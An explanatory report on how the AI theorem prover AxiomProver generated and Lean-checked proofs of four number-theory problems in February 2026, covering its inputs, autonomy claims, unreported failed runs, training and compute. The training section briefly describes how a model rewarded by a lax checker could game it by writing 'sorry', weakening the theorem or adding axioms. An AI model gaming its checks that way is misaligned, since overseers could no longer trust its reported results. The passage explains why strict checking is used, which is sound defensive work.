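# How AxiomProver generated and checked its proofs of four open problems (February 2026)

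## AxiomProver, Lean and the four results

Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, developed AxiomProver, an AI system for proving mathematical theorems. The system takes a problem written in ordinary mathematical language and returns two files, one containing a formal version of the problem and the other a formal proof. Both are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In February 2026 Axiom posted four papers whose main proofs came from AxiomProver, and announced that it had solved four open problems. All four are in or close to number theory, and each proof is only a few pages long when written out for people.

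### The company and the announcement

Carina Hong, who signs research papers as Letong Hong, left Stanford University in 2025 to found Axiom. According to *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hong grew up in Guangzhou, earned degrees in mathematics and physics at MIT, and won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research and a Rhodes scholarship to Oxford. Hong wanted to build an "AI mathematician" that solves problems, finds new ones and verifies its own reasoning.

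Ken Ono, a number theorist and Hong's former mentor, joined Axiom in December 2025 as its fifteenth employee, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. He took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), and became Axiom's "founding mathematician". Ono is an author of all four February papers and already had links to two of the problems. One came from a colleague at a conference. The other was Fel's conjecture, and Ono had recently written a paper with Leonid Fel on the polynomials in it.

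The papers on Fel's conjecture and on partially regular primes are dated 3 February 2026. Two days later Axiom published a blog post, *Proof of Concept* (2026), which covered only Fel's conjecture and presented the work as a case study, "not a sweeping claim about automating research". In March the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. It said in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that five leading journals had accepted papers built on AxiomProver's proofs by late May.

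The February proofs are small compared with Axiom's later work. Among the files whose lengths the four papers give, the longest is the proof about partially regular primes, with about 3,500 lines of Lean. In October the company released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills some 15,000 journal pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. According to 凤凰网, Axiom announced at the end of November a Lean proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis for two families of number fields, building on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had found with the AI model Claude.

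### What the four papers prove

The parity conjecture came from geometry. Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron (2022) studied certain objects on curved surfaces, each with an even or odd "spin parity", in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*. For surfaces of genus zero and one (a sphere and a doughnut), they reduced the problem of finding the parity to a statement about counting pairs of whole numbers. They had numerical evidence for the statement but no proof, and called it "an amusing conjecture in number theory". Dawei Chen brought it to Ono at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings, and the proof is in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*.

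Fel's conjecture concerns numerical semigroups, which can be pictured as the amounts payable with a fixed set of coins. With coins of 3 and 5, one can pay any amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7, which are called the gaps. Algebraists also attach to each semigroup a list of numbers, the degrees of its syzygies (roughly, relations among relations). Fel conjectured a formula for computing certain sums over these degrees from the coins and the gaps. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*.

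Regular primes go back to Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on Fermat's Last Theorem. A prime p is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃, which are fractions that appear in formulas for sums of powers. Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured that about 39% of primes are not regular. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) concerns a weaker condition, which requires only that p divide none of the numerators in an initial part of this list.

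The last problem concerns square-free numbers, which are whole numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1. A square-free number is a dead end if none of the ten digits can be added to its right-hand end to give another square-free number. In *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) work out how common dead ends are.

| Problem | Result in one sentence | Status, December 2026 |
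|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron parity conjecture | For odd k ≥ 3, and any n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k, a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is even or odd exactly as (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is even or odd. | Proved, but only one identity in the proof is in Lean; the July 2026 version of the paper thanks a referee. |
| Fel's conjecture | One explicit formula gives Fel's normalized syzygy sums for every numerical semigroup. | Proved, with the whole proof in Lean; published in a journal. |
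| Partially regular primes | For any fixed α > 1/2, almost every prime p divides none of the Bernoulli numerators with index up to √p/(log p)^α. | Proved, with this theorem fully in Lean; new to the authors' knowledge. |
| Dead ends in square-free digit walks | In every base the dead ends make up a definite share of all whole numbers, given by an exact formula; in base 10 it is about 1.3 in a billion. | Correct and fully in Lean, but Leon Mirsky had proved it in 1947; the authors will not submit it to a journal. |

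In the third row, "almost every" means that the proportion of exceptions among the primes up to X shrinks to zero as X grows. The journal in the second row is the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. Its volume 224 contains the article by Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), which has the same title as the February paper.

### How Lean works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument supplied by a person or, now, an AI. Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a proof either compiles or does not, with no partial credit.

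Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type `Nat`, for natural number. A mathematical statement is also a type, and the objects belonging to that type are the proofs of the statement. Lean's users call such objects terms. To prove something in Lean is therefore to construct a term of the right type, and a false statement is a type for which nobody can construct one. A small lemma shows the parts:

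```lean
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n + n = 2 * m := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the name and the statement, which says that for every natural number n there is a natural number m with n + n = 2m. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, commands that each carry out one step or a routine stretch of the proof. The tactic `refine ⟨n, ?_⟩` supplies n as the required m and leaves a gap, marked by the question mark, for a proof that n + n = 2n. The tactic `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, fills the gap. Together the two tactics build a term, which here is a pair containing the number n and a proof of the equation.

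Lean then passes the term to its kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each proof. The kernel rejects any term that does not have the type the statement requires, whether it came from a professor, a buggy tactic or an unreliable language model. Companies such as Axiom work in Lean because this check means nobody has to trust the AI's own account of why its proof is right.

Someone writing a proof in Lean can put `sorry` in place of any part they haven't finished. If `sorry` replaced `omega` in the lemma above, the lemma would still compile, but Lean would print a warning. A proof that still contains `sorry` is incomplete, so anyone who receives a Lean file looks for it first.

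Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a community library of hundreds of thousands of formalized theorems that any new proof can cite. Whoever writes the proof must formalize anything else it needs. This affected which problems Axiom picked. Chen and colleagues chose Fel's conjecture partly because they expected that a proof would not need a full formal theory of numerical semigroups, which would have been a large project to build.

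Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, and Mathlib relies on all of them throughout. The axiom `propext` makes two statements equal whenever each implies the other. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one, and together with the other two axioms it implies that every statement is either true or false. When a mathematician groups related objects to treat them as one, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, `Quot.sound` makes them equal. An unfamiliar fourth axiom would be suspicious, because an author could use it to assume the result to be proved. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and a leftover `sorry` appears in that list as `sorryAx`. For the parity identity, Chen and colleagues report the three standard axioms and no `sorry`. They ran the checks with AXLE, Axiom's own service for compiling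 and checking Lean files.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. If the first line of the example had read `∃ m : Nat, n + n = m`, the proof would be immediate, with n + n as the m, but the lemma would have nothing to do with even numbers. People have to check this match, called statement fidelity, by reading the statement, which can be hard even for experts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team needed a month to put the statement of one key intermediate theorem into Lean, as Tan notes. AxiomProver itself writes the formal statement, in a file called problem.lean, so a reader who wants to rely on one of its proofs should start there rather than with the much longer solution.lean.

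### Finding, formalizing and checking

Finding a proof means coming up with an argument that would convince a competent mathematician, which people did for more than two thousand years without computers. Formalizing it means writing the statement and the argument in Lean, including the small steps that a paper would skip. Much of Mathlib formalizes theorems that have long been in textbooks. Once the file exists, Lean's kernel checks it automatically.

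The authors gave AxiomProver only the statement of the Chen–Gendron conjecture. It found a way of rewriting the problem that the people who posed it had missed, and reduced the problem to one identity. The authors then asked for a Lean proof of that identity alone, so readers have to check the remaining steps themselves.

For Fel's conjecture and for partially regular primes, the authors gave AxiomProver a statement in ordinary language, and it returned a formal statement and a complete formal proof. It produced no separate informal proof, so the authors had to reconstruct one from the Lean code for each of the two papers.

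AxiomProver had to do slightly more in the dead-ends run, because the input included the question (what share of numbers are dead ends in base b?) but not the answer. It found the formula, stated it in Lean and proved it. The proof is still valid, but Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is new, and neither AxiomProver nor the 21 authors knew of Mirsky's paper when the authors posted their own.

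### The available evidence

The most direct evidence of how AxiomProver made these proofs is each paper's record of the system's input and output: the names of the input files, the Lean version and the authors' statement of how much help the system received. The files are in public repositories, so anyone can read the formal proofs and run Lean on them again. Axiom's blog post and interviews add some detail about the workflow, but the company has a product to promote. Referees and other mathematicians have provided evidence about whether the results are correct, new and interesting.

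There is little evidence about how much time and computation AxiomProver used. The February papers give no running times. Ono told Axios that the system had in some cases taken an open problem to a finished proof in roughly 24 hours, but he did not name the problems. The best figures are for a different task, the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Axiom published the minutes and tokens used on each problem (tokens are the short chunks of text that language models read and write). The first problem, for example, took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

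The four papers do not explain which models the February system used, how Axiom trained them, how the system searched for a proof or what the search cost. According to the introduction to the parity paper, the appendix discusses "the AI architecture", but it covers only the files, the formal statement and the checks. The later papers do not seem to explain the system either, since Axiom's *Selected publications* from September to December 2026 are all works of mathematics.

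## What the papers record about each run

Each of the four February papers has a short passage headed "Process" that lists the files people gave AxiomProver and the files it returned. A run is one execution of the system, from receiving the input files to returning the output files.

### The input and output files

AxiomProver received each problem statement in ordinary mathematical language, written in TeX (the typesetting language of most mathematics papers) or markdown (a simple plain-text format). A configuration file, `.environment`, specified the version of Lean to use. Two of the problems also had a task file with a single line of instructions.

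| Run | Problem statement | Task file | Environment file | What the input left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron parity conjecture (Lean run) | The counting identity behind the conjecture, written in `task.md` | The same file | `lean-4.26.0` | A proof of the identity |
| Fel's conjecture | `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, with the conjecture and the definitions it needs | `task.md`: "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." | `lean-4.26.0` | A proof, or hints towards one |
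| Partially regular primes | `problem.tex`, with the theorem | None | `lean-4.26.0` | A proof, or hints towards one |
| Dead ends | `dead-ends.tex`, with the question for every base b ≥ 2 | `task.md`: "Read dead-ends.tex" | `lean-4.26.0` | A proof, and the answer itself |

The one-line task files added almost nothing. Whatever AxiomProver received about the mathematics was in the problem statement.

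Every run returned the same two files, problem.lean and solution.lean. In the dead-ends run, problem.lean also contains the formula that the system found.

Before the Lean run on the parity conjecture, there was a discovery phase in which AxiomProver received the conjecture and reduced it to the identity. According to Chen and colleagues, the input in that phase did not include Chen and Gendron's paper, the geometry behind the problem or any hint about method, such as a mention of the Jacobi symbols the proof needed. They list no files for this phase, so it is less well documented than the Lean run.

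Two of the repositories also contain a script with worked examples, `examples.sage` for Fel's conjecture and `examples.py` for the parity identity. People wrote these scripts by hand, and AxiomProver did not receive them.

Lean and Mathlib change often, so a proof that compiles under one version may fail under the next. All four papers include a warning about this. The files online may also have changed since February. In the repository for Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues now list Lean 4.34.0-rc2 for the output files, although the original run used 4.26.0. The earliest version of the repository is the best place to look for the exact text that AxiomProver returned.

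### What the authors mean by "autonomous"

Chen and colleagues give different amounts of detail about human help across the papers. For partially regular primes, they write that "No human assistance was provided" and that the main run received no hints. For dead ends, they write that the system found the formula "without any further input". They give the most detail in the July 2026 version of the parity paper, where they explain that running the system "fully autonomously" means nobody gave AxiomProver feedback, hints or corrections from when it received its two input files until it had produced both output files. For Fel's conjecture, they say only that the system provided the two files "autonomously".

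The other three February papers do not define the word. *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models* (Biswal, Ono and Zhang, 2026), a later paper about the coefficients of certain quotients of polynomials, gives a definition similar to the one in the parity paper. There the word means that AxiomProver, once it had the input files, generated both Lean files "without further mathematical intervention in the proof script". Biswal, Ono and Zhang add that they did not write or repair the Lean proofs line by line. Ono and Zhang also co-wrote all four February papers, so they probably used the word in much the same sense throughout.

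Both definitions cover only the time between input and output. People could still have started the system several times, reworded a problem statement after a failure, or picked one output out of several. There is no evidence that Axiom did any of this for the February proofs, but the authors' statements are the only evidence that the runs were autonomous, and they do not rule it out. Lean can't show how a proof was produced, because its kernel accepts a correct proof whoever wrote it.

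### What people did before a run

The researchers picked problems that they expected AxiomProver to be able to formalize. They believed that both Fel's conjecture and the dead-ends problem were within reach of Mathlib. Chen and colleagues also had a mathematical reason to choose Fel's conjecture, because its polynomials had recently appeared in work on series studied by Ramanujan. Axiom called the conjecture a "stress test" in its blog post, which is a little misleading because Chen and colleagues had picked it partly to avoid gaps in Mathlib, one of the main obstacles.

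People also chose the definitions, and that choice can make a problem much easier to formalize. The syzygy degrees in Fel's conjecture come from an algebraic construction called a minimal free resolution, but the conjecture involves only certain sums over those degrees. These sums can be calculated from the coefficients of a single polynomial, and the paper defines them that way. Chen and colleagues call the definition "somewhat ad hoc" but sufficient for the proof. The input file, `Fel_Conjecture.tex`, had its own self-contained set of definitions, so a reader who wants to judge how much they helped could start there.

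For the parity conjecture, Chen and colleagues narrowed the target to the counting identity. The step from the identity to the conjecture depends on two classical results, one due to Eisenstein and the other to Gauss and Schering, which are well known but would have taken extra work to formalize. The researchers say they wanted to test whether AxiomProver could discover new proofs, rather than have it build a library. Their task file included the condition that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. The identity turns out not to need this condition, but it remains in the formal statement, marked as unused.

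The input for partially regular primes contained the exact bound that the authors wanted. It says that the number of exceptional primes up to X is at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α). Chen and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at this bound, but it is the one that a fairly short argument gives:

1. Let m be √X/(log X)^α, the largest index that matters for primes up to X.
2. Apart from a few small primes, every exceptional prime divides at least one of the first m Bernoulli numerators, and so divides their product.
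3. That product has at most a constant times m² different prime factors.
4. Squaring m gives X/(log X)^(2α).

Whoever wrote `problem.tex` may therefore already have had a proof outline in mind. AxiomProver still had to find an argument and supply every detail, since the input contained only the claim. But it did not have to work out how strong a result to aim for, which is often a large part of a mathematician's work. The paper describes the methods as standard for experts in the field.

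### Failed runs and abandoned problems

The February papers report four successes. They do not record how many times AxiomProver was run on each problem, how many of those runs failed, or which other problems were tried and dropped.

There were other runs. Chen and colleagues mention "internal experiments" on partially regular primes in which the system had additional resources, and one of these led to a remark in the paper. AxiomProver also seems to fail sometimes, since Biswal and colleagues write that it "attempts to generate a complete formal proof" and produces the two Lean files "when it succeeds".

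Without a record of the failures, nobody outside Axiom can calculate a success rate. The published papers could be the same whether the company solved four of five open problems it tried (80%) or four of 400 (1%).

Repeated runs on one problem make the system even harder to judge. If each run independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 runs would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers who see only the successful run can't tell whether the system solves such a problem nearly every time or one time in ten. The difference would matter a lot to a mathematician paying for each run.

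A list of successes doesn't show why other problems are missing from it. For example, Axiom Math's later repository *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, which accompanies a May 2026 paper, lists input files for conjectures 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The system may have failed on the missing conjectures, but people may equally have proved them by hand, found them to be false or never given them to the system.

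The 2025 Putnam competition is better evidence in this respect, because the organizers, rather than Axiom, chose the problems. Axiom reports that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. These figures give a success rate only for competition problems, which are self-contained and have known solutions. Even a complete count of Axiom's attempts at open problems would only give the success rate for problems that its mathematicians had already judged to be within reach.

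### How the protocol changed after February

In Axiom's later papers, as in the February ones, people supply a statement of the problem, AxiomProver returns a Lean proof, and the authors name the Lean version. The input varies much more than it did in February, and in some cases it gave the system considerable help.

*ABC Implies That Ramanujan's Tau Function Misses Almost All Primes* (Angdinata, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies which primes appear, up to sign, among the values of Ramanujan's tau function, a sequence of whole numbers. AxiomProver received the usual statement, task and environment files, the TeX source of three earlier papers, and a file called `requirement.md`. This last file contained instructions to assume two things whenever necessary: the abc conjecture, a major conjecture about sums of whole numbers, and a proposition from one of the three papers. The Lean proof therefore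 establishes the theorem only if both assumptions are true. Besides the main theorem, the statement file contained two lemmas that break the problem into separate counts that are easier to bound, so the researchers had already supplied the plan of the proof.

In another case, the input included the proof. *A Quadratic Form Generalization of Rational Dinv* (Huang 2026) proves a theorem about lattice paths, which Kenny Lau of Axiom then formalized with AxiomProver. The task file said "Prove Theorem 1.2", but the system also received a first draft of the paper, with the proofs. Lau's appendix nevertheless describes the formal proof as produced "from a natural-language statement of Theorem 1.2". The February papers contain very similar phrases, which their lists of input files support. In any Axiom paper, the list of input files is more informative than the abstract or the summary.

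Some later runs started from existing Lean code. Biswal and colleagues first had AxiomProver formalize and prove one theorem from its statement. After settling on two more theorems, they gave the system those statements and an exact copy of its earlier output. For *Formalized q-series* (2026), a Lean library on a family of infinite series and products, the input included drafts of library files and, for some theorems, a `problem.lean` file that already contained the formal statement, so AxiomProver did not have to decide how to express those theorems in Lean. For *On a conjecture of Han and Xiong for fractional Gaussian binomial coefficients* (2026), from August, the input contained statements without proofs, but the authors also uploaded AxiomLib, an internal Axiom library with a definition they needed. With such a library, a gap in Mathlib need not rule a problem out.

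Other runs were similar to those in February. The input for *Four-digit Kaprekar dynamics in odd bases* (2026), from June, was a short task file, an environment file and a TeX file with a theorem and two corollaries. *Record Compositions of Alternating Permutations and Noncommutative Symmetric Functions* (Chen, Mogielnicki and Ono, 2026), from July, lists just one input file, a `task.md` with the statements of its three main theorems. Both papers state that AxiomProver was given no proofs.

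By the summer, Axiom's papers normally listed the input files and the Lean version, which moved from 4.26.0 in February to 4.31.0 in July. They also stated more explicitly whether the input contained a proof. Reporting on the number of runs did not improve in the same way. Angdinata and colleagues, Biswal and colleagues, Huang and Lau, and Chen, Mogielnicki and Ono all leave it out.

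## What Axiom has disclosed about the models and the search

Axiom has published the Lean files from the February runs and listed most of the inputs, but it has published very little about how the system produced the proofs. Axiom says that AxiomProver is a system of several AI agents that write proofs in Lean, and that it trains some of its own models. It has not named the models behind the February proofs or explained how the system searched for them. Published work on similar systems gives a good idea of how such searches usually work, but not of which methods Axiom chose.

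### Axiom's own descriptions

Axiom's most specific description of the models and the search is one line in its repository of Putnam proofs, released in January 2026, where it calls AxiomProver "an autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover for Lean 4.21.0". An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, taking an action such as sending a file to Lean, receiving the result and choosing its next action. In a multi-agent system, several of these loops share the work, so one agent might plan a proof while others write the lemmas. An ensemble pools the attempts of several models, because one model may solve a problem that another can't. The line doesn't give the number of agents. It describes the system that took the Putnam exam in December, and by February AxiomProver was writing for Lean 4.26.0, so other parts may have changed too.

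Axiom Math wrote in a blog post of 8 January 2026, *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything*, that AxiomProver did not yet have a geometry engine, a special program for reasoning about figures. Its staff were therefore surprised when the system solved a Putnam problem about circles in a two-coloured plane. The proof was ordinary Lean code, and Axiom's mathematicians had to sketch the figure by hand to follow it. The company also promised a technical report on AxiomProver in the post, but none seems to have appeared.

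The February papers describe the system only in general terms. In the paper on partially regular primes, Chen and colleagues call it "an AI tool currently under development". The blog post on Fel's conjecture has the fullest account of a February run. According to Axiom, AxiomProver translated the conjecture into Lean, planned a series of supporting lemmas, proved them and combined them into a complete proof, with Lean checking every step. Axiom does not explain how the system arrived at the plan, or what it did when a lemma was false or too hard. By April, Biswal and colleagues were describing AxiomProver as "based on autoformalization" and able to start from a statement in either ordinary or formal language.

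The clearest evidence about the models came in March, when Axiom opened AXLE, its service for checking and manipulating Lean files, to the public. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) write in *Releasing AXLE* that the company had used the service to train "our in-house AI models", and had also used it during the Putnam competition and in its work on Fel's conjecture and partially regular primes. Axiom therefore trains its own models. The post does not state that these models wrote the February proofs, although it seems likely that AxiomProver used them.

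Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, has talked more freely about the general approach. In a December 2025 interview with Turing Post, *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, she described it as a hybrid of formal verification and "informal reasoners", meaning language models that work in ordinary mathematical prose. The informal models supply ideas and sketches, and Lean catches the mistakes.

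In the same interview Hong described a planned "AI mathematician" that would combine a prover, a knowledge base of existing mathematics and a conjecturer. The conjecturer would invent new problems for the prover, learn from its successes and failures, and set it harder ones. Only the prover is visible in the February work, and people posed all four problems. If the system already had such a knowledge base, it did not lead anyone to Mirsky's 1947 paper on dead ends.

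### Training a model against Lean

Schneidman and colleagues don't describe how Axiom trained its models. Lean provers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical step, in which the model writes thousands of candidate proofs, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the verdicts serve as the reward. The checks have to be fast, and most take AXLE well under a second.

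Lean is useful here because it checks every step of the argument, whereas a model rewarded for a correct final number can reach it through bad reasoning or luck. This works only if the checker is strict. If it accepted files containing `sorry`, the model would soon learn to write `sorry`. Xin and colleagues warn that a model could likewise learn to restate the theorem as something easier, or to assume an axiom that makes the proof trivial. For this reason AXLE compares each candidate with a separate file containing the original statement.

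Reinforcement learning also helps with the shortage of Lean training data. Hong told Turing Post that there were probably only about 10 million tokens of Lean code in the world, against more than a trillion of Python. A model trained against Lean can produce new examples itself. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, published with a June 2026 interview with Hong, points out that a company can safely add proofs to its training data once Lean has accepted them.

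Training a model to translate problems into Lean is harder than training it to prove them, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so there is no equally good reward. Hong told Thought Economics that this translation, called autoformalization, was at least as important as proving, and that leading models did it very badly because they had seen so little Lean. AxiomProver must still have done it well enough to produce usable statements for the February papers, but Axiom has not explained how it trained the system to do so.

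ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* gives a more detailed but second-hand account of the models, summarizing what appears to be the Latent Space interview. According to this summary, AxiomProver is an ensemble of models. Axiom starts from existing foundation models, preferably open-source ones that are good at code and ordinary language, trains them further on Lean and then applies reinforcement learning. Software generated much of Axiom's large database of Lean proofs.

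All of this is plausible and consistent with the line in the Putnam repository. But the summary contains obvious transcription errors (the Verina benchmark appears as "Code Murina"), and it mentions the $200 million that Axiom raised in March, so it describes the system after the February runs. It is more useful as a guide to what to listen for in the interview than as a record of how the February system worked.

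### From a draft to a finished proof

Xin and colleagues work through a small example of how an agent can build a proof with AXLE's tools. The example comes from a public demonstration, not an AxiomProver run, but its steps are typical of recent provers.

The theorem is about the greatest common divisor of two odd numbers, 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, and the claim is that it divides 2(m − n). With m = 7 and n = 2, for example, the odd numbers are 15 and 5, their greatest common divisor is 5, and 5 divides 10. The reason is simple. Whatever divides both odd numbers also divides their difference, and the difference is 2(m − n). Getting this into Lean takes five steps:

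1. A language model drafts a complete proof. The draft contains two intermediate claims, one that the divisor divides the difference and one that the difference equals 2(m − n). Lean rejects the draft because some of the tactics fail.
2. A tool cuts the two claims out of the draft and turns each into a separate lemma, with `sorry` in place of its proof. It also rewrites the main proof to cite the new lemmas.
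3. The language model proves the first lemma at the first attempt. A repair program, which does not use a language model, proves the second with a single tactic called `grind`.
4. Another tool merges the pieces into one file. It keeps the finished version of each lemma and places every lemma before the point where the proof uses it.
5. AXLE's strict checker confirms that the file proves the original theorem.

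The whole process needed two calls to a language model, one for the draft and one for the first lemma. Xin and colleagues write that a single attempt at a harder problem may involve dozens of turns, and that the agent can apply the same procedure to each unproved piece, splitting a difficult lemma into smaller ones. When a problem is stated in ordinary language, as in February, the system must first write the formal statement.

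The example is easy in that the first draft already had the right idea and only the Lean details were wrong. The plan for an open problem may depend on a false lemma, and then fixing the Lean details will not help. AXLE has a tool that looks for a counterexample to a lemma or tries to prove its negation. If the tool shows that the lemma is false, the agent needs a new plan.

In a May 2026 interview with Madrona, an Axiom investor (*AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*), Hong mentions a method called "Draft, Sketch, and Prove". A model writes an informal proof, turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, and then fills the gaps. Hong gives this as a reason why better informal models also help formal provers, but does not say outright that AxiomProver works this way. If it does, it may have written informal proofs during the February runs. Those drafts would have been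 useful to the authors, who had to reconstruct readable arguments from the Lean code for two of the papers.

The finished files don't show whether AxiomProver works by dividing problems into lemmas. Axiom's 12 Putnam proofs contain between 11 and 78 theorems each, 446 in all, as one would expect from a system that does this, but people also divide long Lean proofs into lemmas. The diagrams that Axiom published with the Putnam proofs show the structure of the final arguments but not the failed attempts.

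### AlphaProof and other designs

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system built around a different kind of search. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) places it in a line of systems that search through individual tactics. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry program, together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

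After each tactic, Lean reports what remains to be proved. A trained model proposes several next tactics, each leading to a different remaining problem, and the possibilities form a tree with far too many branches to try them all. AlphaProof therefore uses a second trained component, a value network, to estimate which branches are promising. When a branch fails, AlphaProof backs up and tries another. Chess and Go programs choose their moves in much the same way.

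Other researchers give a general-purpose language model access to Lean without any special training. For example, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) introduces AxProverBase, a simple system that is not Axiom's despite its name. One agent writes a Lean proof and revises it over many rounds, with access to tools and a memory of earlier attempts. A second agent reviews successful proofs for cheating.

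This simpler approach can work very well. Yao gave several models Lean and a search tool for Mathlib, and tested them on 423 tasks in which a model had to write a program and prove it correct. With up to 50 calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of them. Yao then added tree search in which each branch was a whole agent with its own record of what it had tried. This design solved more of the moderately difficult tasks than a single agent did, and used fewer tokens. The single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where a long uninterrupted effort mattered most. These were programming tasks, so the results may not carry over to research mathematics. Still, they show that quite different designs can reach similar scores, which makes it risky to infer a system's search method from the problems it has solved.

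AxiomProver probably did not rely mainly on tactic-by-tactic search like AlphaProof's. Hong told Madrona that this method was expensive for a start-up and not clearly the only way, and had told Turing Post some months earlier that Axiom was not following AlphaProof's purely formal approach. AXLE's design also suggests this. Xin and colleagues write that AXLE does not support tactic-by-tactic search, because it treats every request separately and does not keep a half-finished proof open between tactics. It works with whole files and lemmas.

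Neither point is conclusive. Axiom could have run a tree search with other software alongside AXLE, and Xin and colleagues recommend a tool called Pantograph for tree search. A system can also search a tree of lemmas instead of tactics, giving up on one way of dividing a problem and trying another. ZenML describes something like this, with AxiomProver repeatedly breaking goals into smaller ones and learning to backtrack.

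AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle and the open-source DeepSeek-Prover also write their proofs in Lean, so the choice of Lean does little to distinguish AxiomProver from its competitors. The larger differences are probably in the models, their training and how each system decides what to try next.

### What is documented and what is not

The table separates what Axiom or the papers' authors have stated about AxiomProver in February from what is common in similar systems. AxiomProver may well have had the features in the last column, but nobody has documented them for these runs.

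| Stage | Documented for February 2026 | Common in similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | AxiomProver wrote problem.lean from a statement in ordinary language. | People often supply the formal statement. |
| Plan | For Fel's conjecture, AxiomProver put together a plan of supporting lemmas. | A model first writes an informal proof, then a Lean outline with gaps. |
| Writing the proof | AxiomProver wrote the lemmas and the Lean code. | Models trained against Lean write it, or general-purpose models with access to Lean. |
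| Errors | For Fel's conjecture, Lean checked every step. | An agent reads Lean's errors, isolates the failing step and tries again. |
| Assembly | AxiomProver returned one complete solution.lean. | Software merges lemmas from separate attempts. |

Axiom's papers, repositories and blog posts about the February runs leave out most of what an engineer would need to build the system again:

- The base models, their sizes and who made them. Axiom's own models may have done all the work, or they may have shared it with commercial models from other companies.
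- The training data. It would be especially useful to know whether it included Mirsky's paper or later work that cites it, because a model could then have picked up the answer to the dead-ends problem during training.
- The search procedure, including how the system chose between plans and when it gave up on one.
- The number of agents, what each of them did and how many ran at the same time.

These gaps do not make the proofs less reliable, but they make it harder to tell what the February results are evidence of. If most of the mathematical ideas came from a general-purpose model that anyone can pay to use, other groups could probably get similar results with a fairly simple agent. If the ideas came from Axiom's own training, the results are stronger evidence of the value of learning from Lean. The public evidence fits either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

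Hong may have filled in some of the details in recorded interviews. The MAD Podcast's *AI That Can Prove It’s Right* (26 February 2026) has a four-minute chapter on AxiomProver's architecture, followed by shorter ones on synthetic data and the cost of running the system. The Latent Space interview in June covers the system and its training for more than eight minutes.

Axiom has also released a little more about its later work, writing in its October account of the finite simple groups project that its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents". This rough number comes from a vastly larger project eight months later, in which people directed the agents as they worked, so it does not indicate how many agents AxiomProver used in February.

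## How much time and computation the proofs took

Axiom has not said publicly how much time or computation the February proofs took. None of the four papers gives a running time, token count, hardware or price. Axiom's blog post on Fel's conjecture also omits these figures, as does the public repository for that proof, where Chen and colleagues list only the files and the instructions for checking them. Axiom does record time and token use for at least some runs, since it published the minutes and tokens used for the 2025 Putnam competition.

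The Putnam figures are the best guide to the February runs, although they come from exam problems and a slightly earlier version of the system.

### The Putnam figures

The Putnam exam has two three-hour sessions of six problems each (A1 to A6 and B1 to B6). According to Axiom Math, a proctor gave its staff each set of problems after the session had begun on 6 December 2025. The table below shows which eight problems AxiomProver had solved by the end of the exam at 16:00 Pacific time. The first four columns of figures come from Axiom's repository, and the last is the number of tokens divided by the number of lines.

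| Problem | Solved | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Lines of Lean | Tactics | Tokens per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | During the exam | 110 | 7 | 652 | 561 | 10,700 |
| A2 | During the exam | 185 | 6 | 556 | 581 | 10,800 |
| A3 | During the exam | 165 | 8 | 1,333 | 1,701 | 6,000 |
| A4 | During the exam | 107 | 8 | 960 | 1,107 | 8,300 |
| A5 | Afterwards | 518 | 9.1 | 2,054 | 3,074 | 4,400 |
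| A6 | Afterwards | 259 | 16 | 588 | 670 | 27,200 |
| B1 | During the exam | 270 | 7 | 1,386 | 1,841 | 5,100 |
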